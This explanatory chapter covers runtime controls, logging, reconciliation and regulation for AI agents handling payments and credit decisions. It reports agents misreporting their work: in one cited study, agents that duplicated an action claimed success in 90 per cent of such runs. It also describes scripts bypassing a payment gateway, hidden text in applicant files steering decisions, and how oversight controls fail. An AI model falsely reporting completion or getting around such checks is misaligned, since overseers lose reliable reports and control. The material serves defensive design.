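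Article 19 requires providers, the firms that develop a system or market it under their name, to retain the logs they control. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law already requires.

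These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that year, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

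The Act's high-risk list does not include home insurance payouts. For systems that are on the list, keeping logs for six months may not be enough, since a customer could dispute a decision after a year. Zhao also points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system. A firm could keep every log the article requires and still be unable to show that a person approved every payment. In late September 2026, an international standard on AI logging was at the final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval.

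### Keeping evidence and protecting privacy

The evidence for one payout can include a claimant's name, bank account, address and photographs of the home. Keeping all this for years helps an auditor, but it also lets a thief find it in one place, and courts may order the insurer to hand it over.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies, which favours keeping records. But it also limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose and gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions that include legal duties to keep it and the defence of legal claims. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not justify keeping every document an agent has read.

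One remedy is to store a hash in place of a sensitive value, as Racioppi's design does with selected arguments of a tool call. If a dispute arises, the insurer can produce the account number from its payment system and show that it matches the hash. But a plain hash of a short number offers little protection, because an ordinary computer can try all 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers within minutes. The insurer should add a long random value to the number before hashing and store that value separately.

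Redaction removes content after a set period while preserving the chain. This works in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls, because each record's hash covers a digest of the content rather than the encrypted content itself. The software can clear the old content and add a record of the redaction. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts content from the start and lets the operator disclose one event at a time, so an auditor who examines one payout doesn't see other people's.

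These techniques let the insurer keep each item for a different period. It might keep photographs until the deadline for disputing a claim has passed, the decision and policy version for several years, and the anchored hashes indefinitely. Each period should depend on the item's purpose and the applicable law. The insurer also has to delete backups and any copies it saved for replay, or the claimant's data will survive the redaction.

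Every deletion destroys some evidence. Once the invoice is deleted, the insurer can still show that the gateway checked a document with a certain hash before payment. But it can no longer rerun a decision that used the invoice's contents, and an investigator who later suspects the repair firm can't examine the invoice for signs of forgery.

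## Reconciliation: checking what happened against what was allowed

An insurer's evidence records can be intact and still omit a payment, so the insurer also has to reconcile the payments it authorised with its bank's ledger.

### Permission, dispatch and effect

Checking a payout requires a separate source for each of three facts: that the deciding program permitted it, that the gateway sent an instruction to the bank, and that the bank moved the money. One fact doesn't establish another, because a grant can expire before the gateway uses it, and the bank can reject an instruction because the account has closed. Money can also move without a grant if somebody pays through the bank's website.

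| Fact | Source | What the source leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission | The deciding program's list of grants | Whether the gateway used the grant |
| Dispatch | The gateway's log of its calls | Whether the bank acted on the call |
| Effect | The bank's ledger | Whether anyone at the insurer authorised the payment |

The bank's ledger is the *system of record*, the authoritative account of what happened. A hospital would use the patient's chart, and a law firm would check its filings against the court's docket.

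Even an accurate gateway log can't replace the ledger, because a payment may have gone through even if the connection dropped or the bank's system returned an error. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) makes this point about web services in general, where an error message alone does not prove that nothing happened.

Zhao illustrates the use of three sources with an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. For one email, the authorisation server records a user's approval at 10:02:11, the agent's log identifies the resulting grant, and the mail gateway records the delivery four seconds later. All three show the same recipient and attachment hash. For another email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the authorisation server has no matching grant. The firm's policy requires a grant,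 so this email broke the policy even though the agent's log appears to show that a person agreed to it.

### Matching two lists

To reconcile its payouts, the insurer matches two lists by a shared identifier. Let *A* be the list of authorised actions and *E* the list of effects in the system of record. Each entry has an identifier, *k*, and details such as the payee, account and amount. Comparing the lists can give four results:

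| Result | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Matched | *k* is in both lists and the details agree |
| Authorised but absent | *k* is in *A* but not in *E* |
| Present but unauthorised | *k* is in *E* but not in *A* |
| Present but different | *k* is in both lists but the details disagree |

The comparison should use *multisets*, which keep track of repeated items. An ordinary set contains each item only once, so two payments with the same identifier would count as one. With multisets, each grant can match only one payment, and a second payment under the same grant is left over as unauthorised.

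The insurer also has to search in both directions. Looking up each grant in the ledger reveals missing payments, but not payments made without a grant. To find those, someone has to start from the ledger and look for a grant that matches each payment.

All this depends on the bank receiving the identifier and returning it on the statement. Without it, staff have to match payments by payee, amount and date, which fails when one claimant should receive two equal payouts. In another of Zhao's examples, an email has no identifier and the authorisation server has lost its log for that hour. The auditor can't tell whether the email had a grant, so Zhao leaves the question undecided and reports the lost log as a separate failure.

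### A day of 1,000 payouts

Suppose the insurer issues grants for 1,000 payouts in one day, and the bank's ledger for that day shows 1,001 payments.

| Payout | Insurer's grants | Bank's ledger | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 997 ordinary payouts | One grant each | One payment each, with the same details | Matched |
| Payout 212 | $3,200 | $3,200, twice | One payment matched, one unauthorised |
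| Payout 540 | $4,800 | $4,080 | Present but different |
| Payout 871 | $4,380 | Nothing | Authorised but absent |
| No identifier | None | $1,900 to a roofing firm | Present but unauthorised |

The two totals are equal because the extra $3,200 and $1,900 offset the missing $4,380 and the $720 shortfall on payout 540. Someone who compared only the totals would therefore conclude that nothing was wrong. Comparing only the number of payments would lead them to look for one stray payment, and they might stop after finding it.

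The bank made payout 212, but its acknowledgement got lost, so the insurer's software tried again. An old program swapped two digits in payout 540. A forgotten script with a saved password paid the roofing firm. The gateway sent payout 871 after the bank's daily cut-off, so that difference isn't an error and the payment will appear the next morning.

Staff need to set such timing differences aside before they interpret what remains. Otherwise, an insurer might treat payout 871 as lost and pay it again. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) tests this approach with a different kind of ledger, a firm's own record of its AI usage, which it compares with the provider's bill. The researchers planted known discrepancies, including usage that moved into the next billing period and usage the firm had never recorded. After removing the effects of timing, price changes and unused capacity, they estimated the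 unrecorded usage to within 0.24 percentage points of the bill.

### Preventing the duplicate

The insurer could have prevented the second payment on payout 212 by making the operation *idempotent*, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. The gateway would give each payout one identifier and send it with every attempt, and the bank would respond to a repeat by returning the result of the first payment.

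The gateway must also keep a record of each instruction to be sent. In a single database transaction, it marks the grant as used and writes the payment instruction, with its identifier, to a table called an *outbox*. A second program, the relay, reads the outbox, sends the instruction and records the bank's reply. If the relay crashes before sending, the instruction is still in the outbox. If it crashes after sending but before recording the reply, it sends the instruction again under the same identifier.

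The outbox alone can't show whether an unrecorded payment went through. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across several computers, tested this problem by stopping an agent just after an outside service had completed the third of six steps, before the agent could record it. The restarted agent caused 18 duplicate effects over six runs when it had no journal of earlier steps, and none when it had a journal and the service recognised repeated requests. Every run eventually produced the correct output, so checking only the output would have missed the duplicates.

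Checking whether a payment went through before trying again does not reliably prevent an agent from duplicating it. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated services, including billing and email, and told them to perform every action exactly once. When the service had carried out a request and only the acknowledgement was missing, the six strongest models duplicated the action in just 0.5 per cent of runs, because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56 per cent of runs, with GPT-6 Astra doing best at 25 per cent. When the network delivered one request twice without any error, the six models duplicated the action in 74 per cent of runs.

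Li proves that checking can't fully solve the problem. Suppose a payment request times out and the ledger has no record of it. The bank may never have received the request, or it may still be processing it, and the agent can't tell which. An agent that eventually resends lost requests will also resend slow ones, and the claimant will be paid twice. Waiting helps if the bank guarantees a maximum delay. In Li's tests, a two-minute wait was almost always enough when every late request took 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait led to exactly one action in only 84 per cent of runs.

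With a stable identifier, the gateway can resend a request until it gets a reply, and the bank will act on it only once. When Li let every simulated service accept such identifiers, the duplicate rate across four models fell from 28 to 4 per cent. Most of the remaining duplicates came from runs in which the agent sent the first attempt without an identifier, and a few from runs in which it made up a new one for the retry. The gateway should therefore assign the identifier itself.

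*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives a formula for one:

`k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)`

The payload is the content of the action, and the last item is a block of time, such as an hour. A retry in the next block would get a new identifier and could cause a duplicate. Two legitimate, identical payments in the same block would share an identifier, so the second would never go out. The single-use number in the insurer's release artifact avoids both problems.

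Retry settings in ordinary software can undo this protection. When Li added automatic retries that the model could not see and that had no identifiers of their own, the share of runs with exactly one action fell from 72 to 50 per cent. The insurer also cannot rely on the agent to report the mistake. In 90 per cent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent stated in its final report that it had completed the task.

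### Eight effects outside the gateway

An identifier doesn't help with the $1,900 payment, which never went through the gateway. In an experiment published in August 2026, Salas tested whether reconciliation would detect effects that occur outside the gateway. A central service acted as the gateway, admitting proposals and placing them in an outbox. A relay carried them out through a separate service, which kept its own journal of every effect. In two of the three arms, a script also used a direct credential to cause eight effects that bypassed the central service.

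| Arm | Commands authorised | Effects in the outside journal | Effects outside the central service | Detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every effect through the central service, with reconciliation | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct credential, without reconciliation | 18 | 26 | 8 | 0 |
| Direct credential, with reconciliation | 18 | 26 | 8 | 8 |

The central service's own ledger looked complete in every arm. It showed a consistent history of 18 authorised commands even when 26 effects had occurred, and only comparison with the outside journal revealed the other eight. Reconciliation found them within 61 to 130 milliseconds and raised no false alarms in the first arm. Each arm also included a lost acknowledgement, and the retry did not create a duplicate.

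The experiment ran on one computer, with scripted scenarios and proposals that a model had produced earlier. Salas also built the outside journal to include every effect. The perfect score therefore shows that the comparison works when the outside journal is complete, but it can't be used to predict how many unauthorised payments a real insurer would catch. Detection did not reverse any of the eight effects.

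### Comparing before a change is final

Some systems allow the comparison while a change is still easy to cancel. EffectMatch, the design by Zhang and colleagues, runs a database update inside a transaction that it can still undo. It collects every write to the covered tables, including those the database makes automatically, and compares them with the approved *manifest*, the list of changes the action may make.

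The comparison's verdict is *exact* if the two lists agree, *diverged* if they differ, and *indeterminate* if the software can't establish that it saw every change. EffectMatch makes the update permanent and lets later steps begin only if the verdict is exact. The manifest has to come from the application or the person in charge, because an agent that wrote its own manifest would be approving its own work.

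Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch by introducing faults such as missing writes, altered values and extra changes, and repeated each case three times.

| Tasks | Wrong results saved without the comparison | Wrong results saved with EffectMatch | Correct runs saved with EffectMatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 database tasks | 27 | 0 | 9 of 9 |
| 12 business tasks | 117 | 0 | 36 of 36 |
| 206 business tasks | 492 | 0 | 618 of 618 |

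For the 3 database tasks and the 12 business tasks, the researchers worked out the permitted changes in advance from the request, the starting data and the business rules. For the other 206 tasks, they used the saved result of an earlier correct run. The test on those 206 tasks shows that EffectMatch can detect departures from a known answer, but an insurer would have to specify that answer before the agent acts.

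Simpler checks missed the faults because nothing had visibly failed. Software that cancelled an update only when a tool returned an error saved all 117 wrong results in the 12 business tasks. It also rejected 12 of the 27 results in which a duplicated write had left the final data correct, while EffectMatch saved all 27. In a timing test on 18 tasks, EffectMatch typically added about one millisecond, excluding model time and network delay.

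EffectMatch can't undo a change in an outside system such as a bank, so it can only compare the result afterwards and hold back the next step. The researchers tested this on GitHub, a website for software projects, by changing an issue's title after the agent's request. EffectMatch detected the mismatch in all 40 runs and blocked the dependent work, but the wrong title stayed on the site. Similarly, if a payout were duplicated, EffectMatch could stop a letter telling the claimant that the case is settled, but not the payment.

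### What reconciliation misses

A bank statement covers only the accounts at that bank. If the insurer has forgotten an old account at another bank, reconciliation will miss any payment from it. Someone therefore has to keep a list of every account and system through which the agent could act, much as complete mediation requires a list of every route.

Some effects leave no entry in any system of record. For example, an agent might include a claimant's medical report in a search it sends to an outside website. Salas counts this as an effect even if the tool is nominally read-only, because nobody can undo the disclosure. The bank's ledger won't show it, and the website's owner has no reason to tell the insurer.

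A matched payment can also be wrong. The fraudulent kitchen claim would match perfectly, since the bank paid exactly what the insurer had authorised.

Losses can grow until the next comparison. If a faulty script pays out $4,800 every ten minutes, a daily reconciliation could let through 144 payments, worth $691,200, while an hourly one would limit the loss to about $28,800. Even an hour can be too long in some businesses. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. More frequent checks catch errors sooner, but they also produce more timing differences, because more payments are still in progress at each check.

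### After a mismatch

The insurer should first stop whatever could make the problem worse. For the $1,900 payment, that means disabling the script's password before anyone investigates who set it up. For payout 871, it means not sending a new payment while the old one may still arrive. Similarly, in 90 test runs where the process crashed after saving a correct result but before recording the verdict, EffectMatch held back dependent work every time until someone could reconcile the two.

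The next step is *compensation*, a new action meant to offset an earlier one. Database researchers developed the idea in the 1980s under the name *saga*. A saga divides a long task into smaller steps, each paired with a step that undoes it. If one fails, the software runs the undoing steps in reverse order. *AtomicFaaS* (2026), a design for cloud software, lists three ways this falls short of a true reversal. Other systems can read and act on the original action's effect until the compensation runs. Some effects, such as a sent email, have no compensation. And the compensation restores only an equivalent state, which may be wrong. If the insurer recovers the extra $3,200 from payout 212, its balance is right again, but the claimant may have already spent the money and now be overdrawn.

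Compensation also needs its own permission. Salas treats it as a new proposal that the current rules may refuse, and *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, also requires separate authorisation. Otherwise, an automatic refund rule would be another way to move money without a grant, and a false mismatch could trigger the reversal of a legitimate payout. The missing $720 on payout 540 needs a new grant too, because the gateway has already used the original one.

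It is easier to decide in advance which actions the insurer can compensate for. Tallam sorts them into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. Few designs give a firm much help with recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found a mechanism for undoing changes in only 27 of the 435 works it classified.

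The insurer also has to tell the claimant on payout 212 that the second payment was a mistake before she spends it, and promptly ask the bank to recall it. It has to tell the manager responsible for the gateway about the $1,900 too, since that shows there is another route to the money.

Finally, someone has to correct each cause by giving the retry a stable identifier, repairing the old program, and either routing the script through the gateway or closing its route. The survey recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If the insurer later finds that an account record was false, it can then list all the payments that relied on that record and check only those.

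Corrections must not hide the original mismatch. In Liu and colleagues' monitor for withdrawn permissions, a late confirmation from a gateway can't erase a violation already recorded. The same rule suits the roofing payment. If the insurer did owe the firm $1,900, a manager can approve the payment afterwards, but the approval should carry its true date so the record still shows that the money left without a grant.

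## Financial services

Since 2011, US stockbrokers have had to run automatic checks on orders before sending them to an exchange. The duty comes from Rule 15c3-5, the *market access rule*, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. The rule applies whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent chose the trade.

### The market access rule

A broker with direct access to a market needs controls "reasonably designed" to block three kinds of order:

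- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders whose price or size is outside set bounds, either singly or over a short period
- orders that look like duplicates

The broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply with the rule.

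Like a gateway, these checks act just before an order leaves the firm. But they are coarser than the gate on the insurance payout. The rule does not require a release artifact for each order, so an order that nobody wanted can pass if it stays within the limits.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012. Although no AI was involved, a mistake on one server cost the firm more than $460 million, according to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

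Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders and send those to the market. In late July, a Knight technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS but missed the eighth. No one checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and didn't retest Power Peg.

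On the morning of 1 August, 212 parent orders reached the eighth server. For each one, Power Peg kept sending child orders, however many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, almost 19,000 per parent order. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

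Knight did have controls, but none of them stopped the orders.

| What Knight had | Why it did not help |
| --- | --- |
| Checks on customers' orders before they reached SMARS | SMARS created the excess orders after these checks |
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | The cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened for the opening auction, as these 212 had |
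| A $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades collected | The limit was not linked to anything that could block an order |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It showed trades only after they had happened, gave no alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy |
| 97 automatic emails before the market opened, mentioning Power Peg | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |

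The SEC also found that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a control could be simple. Suppose a customer wants *Q* shares, SMARS has already traded *F* of them, and child orders for another *U* are still open. A new child order for *q* shares should go out only if:

`F + U + q ≤ Q`

This is a form of reconciliation fast enough to work as a gate. Another part of Knight's order system had detected that the parent orders were complete, but SMARS never received that information.

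Knight's existing checks were also in the wrong place. A gate has to come after the last component that can change or multiply an action. If a gateway approves an agent's order for 1,000 shares and passes it to a program like SMARS, that program could repeat the purchase many times under one valid release artifact.

When the rule took effect, Knight's staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, another Knight system traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send bad orders. In March 2012, its chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" for complying with the rule, which the SEC considered different from certifying that the controls complied.

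Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Singapore's SAFR proposal

The market access rule covers only orders to securities markets. *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) proposes a similar check before other financial actions by AI agents, such as payments, credit approvals and insurance settlements. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published the proposal on 3 July 2026 with a group of financial institutions and technology firms. The check is needed because agents act too fast for people to intervene in practice, according to MAS's announcement in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026).

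Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI* (2026) describes four components that share a structured record called the *governance envelope*, which states what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence.

1. **Agent identity** confirms that the proposal comes from an agent in the firm's register.
2. **The controls repository** holds the firm's rules, drawn from regulation, internal policy, product terms and customers' mandates.
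3. **The disposition engine** checks the action against the relevant rules and chooses one of four outcomes.
4. **The audit log** keeps a tamper-evident record of every decision.

The outcomes might work as follows for an agent that moves money between a company's accounts and pays its suppliers. The examples are invented.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deny | The action does not go ahead | A payment to someone outside the agent's mandate |
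| Escalate | A person decides first | A large payment to a new supplier |
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | A routine payment within the mandate |
| Observe | The action goes ahead, with a flag for monitoring | A permitted payment at an unusual hour |

"Observe" does not hold anything back, so a firm should use this outcome only for actions it can reverse or afford to get wrong.

Firms can connect SAFR to an agent in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. The agent can produce the governance record before each action, or a gateway can intercept the calls that an existing agent makes to outside systems. Inline code in the agent receives more information about the task, but a gateway is harder to bypass if it holds the only credential. Under either method, the stated reason for an action may come from the model and deserves no more trust than the model's other explanations.

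The announcement says that firms have applied SAFR to payments and treasury work, document review in wealth management, and drafting material for clients. Fintech News Singapore names Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, OCBC, Bank of Singapore and Manulife among the firms behind the examples. The announcement gives no error rates or other measurements, so it does not show how well the design works. None of the four components compares authorised payments with a bank's ledger, so a firm would still need to reconcile them separately.

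SAFR is an industry proposal, although the regulator took part in it. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) states that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not anticipate future guidance or expectations. A bank in Singapore therefore does not breach any duty merely by using a different design.

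### Duties and guidance elsewhere

Several binding US rules apply to an agent's work, though regulators wrote them without agents in mind. The documents that discuss agents directly have less legal force.

| Text | Status | What it means for an AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule 15c3-5 | Binding on brokers with market access | Automatic limits on its orders |
| Rule 17a-4 | Binding on broker-dealers | Records of its orders and of the controls on them |
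| Regulation B | Binding on US lenders | Accurate reasons when it contributes to a refusal of credit |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | Guidance | Restrictions that a firm should consider |
| SR 26-2 | Guidance that excludes agentic AI | No specific expectations |
| SAFR | Industry proposal | One possible design for a gate |

Rule 17a-4 sets out how long broker-dealers must keep their records and in what form. A firm may store electronic records so that nobody can overwrite them, or use a system that logs each change well enough to recreate the original. The market access rule requires brokers to keep a written description of their controls as part of these records. Knight's description was incomplete and partly inaccurate, and its staff had to correct it before they could evaluate the controls.

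Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, more directly affects what an agent's evidence record must contain. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) examines how the regulation affects AI agents. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered". In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained that a lender using AI couldn't just pick the nearest reason from a sample form. The bureau withdrew that explanation in May 2025, but the duty is in the regulation, and amendments that took effect in July 2026 left it unchanged.

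A lender therefore has to know what led to each refusal. If one agent retrieves documents, a second turns them into a score and a third refuses the loan, a record of the score alone is not enough. Guda and colleagues point out that a manipulated document creates a further problem. If hidden text in an applicant's file causes the refusal but the lender's letter gives low income as the reason, the letter is inaccurate, even if the lender followed its usual procedure.

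FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, treated AI agents as a separate topic for the first time in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. In it, FINRA suggests guardrails that restrict what agents can do, and reminds firms that they remain responsible for decisions that generative AI influences. FINRA's annual reports list matters for firms to consider and do not create new rules, so Guda and colleagues overstate the status of such a guardrail when they call it "FINRA-mandated". The duty to supervise a broker's business comes from FINRA's rulebook and applies whether or not the broker uses AI agents.

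US banks receive even less specific guidance. In April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with SR 26-2. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks have to rely on their general risk management. The exclusion doesn't exempt a bank's agent from Regulation B or any other law.

The EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* that the data protection rules on automated decisions can cover a credit score if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender can't avoid those rules just by having another company calculate the score. The AI Act's logging duties will also cover most credit scoring once they apply.

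### A customer-identification system in production

Guda and colleagues based their analysis on a system they had deployed to run *know your customer* (KYC) checks, which establish who an applicant is, for a US consumer credit product. They do not name the lender, its audit records are confidential, and they give only approximate figures, so outsiders cannot verify the results.

An orchestrating agent runs four others in a fixed sequence to verify identity documents, retrieve credit bureau data, work out which bank-transfer rules apply, and decide whether the applicant needs extra verification. It then recommends passing, referring or rejecting the applicant, with reasons. All tool calls go through one software layer, the gateway.

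The old process combined fixed rules with manual work. It handled about 100 cases a day, with a median time of two to three days per case. After the change, the system resolved about four in five cases the same day, and people resolved the rest within a week. A week is longer than the old median, though the difficult cases may have been slow before too. The paper does not report how many decisions were correct under either process.

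Guda and colleagues also do not give the new daily volume, but they do say what limits it. If service *j* accepts *R_j* calls per hour and each case needs *d_j* of them, throughput *T* can't exceed the lowest of these ratios:

`T ≤ min_j (R_j / d_j)`

An identity service that accepts 300 calls an hour can support at most 150 cases an hour if each case needs two calls, and hiring more reviewers would not raise that limit.

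### Five invariants and a test of the record

The system is meant to satisfy five conditions in every case, which Guda and colleagues call control invariants.

| Invariant | What must be true | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1: case-bound continuity | Every tool call, policy lookup, model call and decision carries the same case identifier | An auditor can find all the events in one case |
| C2: least-privilege tool access | Each agent uses only the tools allowed for its role and task | An agent cannot exceed its task |
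| C3: current-policy grounding | Every rule applied is an approved version in force at the time | Decisions follow the lender's present rules |
| C4: inference-boundary redaction | The model receives only selected fields, without personal data | Less data leaves the lender, and hidden instructions have fewer ways in |
| C5: decision-evidence reconstruction | The case identifier is enough to recover the tools, policy, redactions and factors | The lender can give accurate reasons for a refusal |

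C2 addresses a problem that auditors found in the original set-up. The lender's access system was designed for accounts that each belonged to an employee with a job description, so the agents ended up with broad service accounts that no role justified. Nobody had misused the accounts, but the excess access was still a control failure.

After the agents reach a decision, and before the system saves the outcome, a program tries to reconstruct the case from the log:

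1. It fetches every event with the case identifier. If there are none, it returns FAILED.
2. It checks that no sequence number is missing and every event is well formed. Otherwise, it returns FAILED.
3. It looks for a record of the policy applied. If there is none, it returns INCOMPLETE.
4. If a model took part, it checks that every model call has a redaction record and contained no personal data. Otherwise, it returns FAILED.
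5. It looks for a decision and at least one tool call. If either is missing, it returns INCOMPLETE.
6. It checks that it can trace the chain of events and that the invariants hold. Otherwise, it returns INCOMPLETE.
7. If every check passes, it returns COMPLETE.

The system saves the outcome only after a COMPLETE result and sends every other case to a person. The decision therefore requires good evidence. In a more typical system, the lender might not discover a missing record until a rejected applicant complains months later.

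Guda and colleagues prove that, for any case *c*, the program's answer matches the five invariants exactly:

`COMPLETE(c) ⇔ C1(c) ∧ C2(c) ∧ C3(c) ∧ C4(c) ∧ C5(c)`

The sixth step checks the invariants directly, so this result depends mostly on whether the log reflects what happened. The proof assumes that every tool call passes through the gateway and every model call passes through the redaction step. If a script contacts the credit bureau directly, the call does not appear in the log, and the program can return COMPLETE for a case that broke the rules. Guda and colleagues consider this the main way the guarantee fails in practice.

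The proof also assumes that the log includes every field the checks use, that the permissions and policy labels are correct, that the redaction software runs where the lender may lawfully process the data, and that nobody can rewrite the log. Even if all four assumptions hold, COMPLETE means only that the lender can reconstruct the decision, and the lender may still have misidentified the applicant.

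Redaction also leaves some room for manipulation, because a crafted value in one of the selected fields can still influence the model. An auditor can detect this by comparing the decision with what the policy implies, but not if the policy would also allow the manipulated decision.

### Three problems in the deployment

In the most serious failure, the agents kept applying a superseded policy. The compliance team had dropped the extra verification step for applicants above a certain credit score. An automatic feed delivered the new policy, but the agents could not use it until a person approved it, so in the meantime they still put these applicants through the extra step. Internal audit found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. The unnecessary checks also raised a possible consumer protection issue.

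The reconstruction program might not have caught this. The old policy was still the latest approved version, so a case decided under the wrong rule could have a perfect record and pass all seven steps. Guda and colleagues propose that once a newer version arrives, the system should send affected cases to a person until someone approves or rejects the new version. Slow sign-off would then leave cases waiting for review instead of causing wrong decisions. However, they inconsistently describe the sign-off step as both a cause of the failure and part of the remedy.

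The second problem was that the tools' logs did not include the lender's identifier for each application. Engineers could use the logs to find faults, but an auditor who started from a refusal could not reliably find the document lookups and policy checks behind it. The team made the identifier mandatory in every call, after which internal audit could reconstruct the full sequence for any case. But the team had to change, retest and revalidate every tool, which would have been unnecessary if the original designs had included the identifier.

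The third problem remains unsolved. The product required two-factor authentication through both a mobile number and an email address, but about one in nine legitimate applicants had only one that worked. Many had lost access to an old email account. These applicants could not complete the automated process, even if they were creditworthy. The lender considered a separate route for them but decided that a single channel was not secure enough and that a recovery process would cost too much.

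Counting these applicants also lowers the headline result. The four in five resolved the same day included only cases that entered the system. Out of 900 applicants, about 100 would never enter it and about 640, or 71 per cent of all applicants, would get an answer the same day. The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 the old process would have served.

It is unclear whether the exclusion is unlawful. The 2026 amendments to Regulation B removed the test for rules that appear neutral but disadvantage a protected group, although state laws may still apply one. A gate can't detect this kind of harm because the people affected never trigger an agent action for it to check.

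### What JPMorganChase describes

Guda and colleagues describe one product at an unnamed lender. A large bank's plans are the subject of JPMorganChase's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. It lists eight practices for governing agents:

- tracing each action to the agent that took it
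- restricting the environment in which an agent works
- giving it an identity with no more access than it needs
- checking its actions as they happen
- defining which actions need a person
- testing it before and during use
- being able to stop it
- naming a person who is accountable for it

Several of these closely match the requirements of high-assurance gating. The bank argues that checks before deployment may be insufficient for highly autonomous agents, and that firms should consider authorising actions before they take effect. It wants records showing who authorised a material action, within what limits, and how that authority passed from one agent to another. Reconciliation is not one of the eight, perhaps because banks already do it for other reasons.

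JPMorganChase considers human approval important for irreversible or high-impact actions, but says automatic controls are also needed because human approval has practical limits. It recommends examining patterns of approvals and overrides for signs that reviewers are rubber-stamping requests. It also wants agents to recognise when a system they depend on is failing and to avoid making the problem worse by retrying repeatedly.

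The submission is weaker evidence of what the bank currently runs. It describes a framework "we are building today" for more advanced future agents, and acknowledges that many of these practices are new and unevenly adopted across the industry. Most of its recommendations are steps that firms "should consider". The bank also asks regulators not to prescribe specific technical controls, which would leave it more freedom. It points out that a bank that buys an agent may be unable to inspect or control it properly unless the supplier provides the means, and this point is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

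### Agent Reliability Profiles

When two banks both claim to have runtime controls, a regulator can't easily tell whether they mean the same thing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for each agent in use, which would record a testable claim that the agent works reliably within a stated boundary. Mike Hsu formerly headed the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks.

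The boundary of a deployed agent *D* has four parts, with separate lists for permitted and prohibited actions:

`S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)`

A Profile of the KYC system might fill them in like this.

| Part | What it specifies | For the KYC system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T: autonomy tier | How much the agent does alone, and who takes over when it can't continue | T3: it handles whole cases and hands uncertain ones to a person |
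| O: operational design domain | Where the agent may work | US applicants for one credit product who have two contact channels |
| A⁺ and A⁻: action classes | What it may and may not do | It may look up records and recommend an outcome, but may not move money |
| C: control envelope | What contains it | The gateway, the redaction step and the reconstruction program |

The tiers run from T0, where the agent only reads or suggests, to T4, where it acts without real-time approval and software blocks anything outside its boundary. The full Profile adds the supporting evidence, minimum performance levels, a period of validity, and the identity of the issuer. A firm cannot issue a Profile if the agent fails a safety minimum, however well the agent performs on average.

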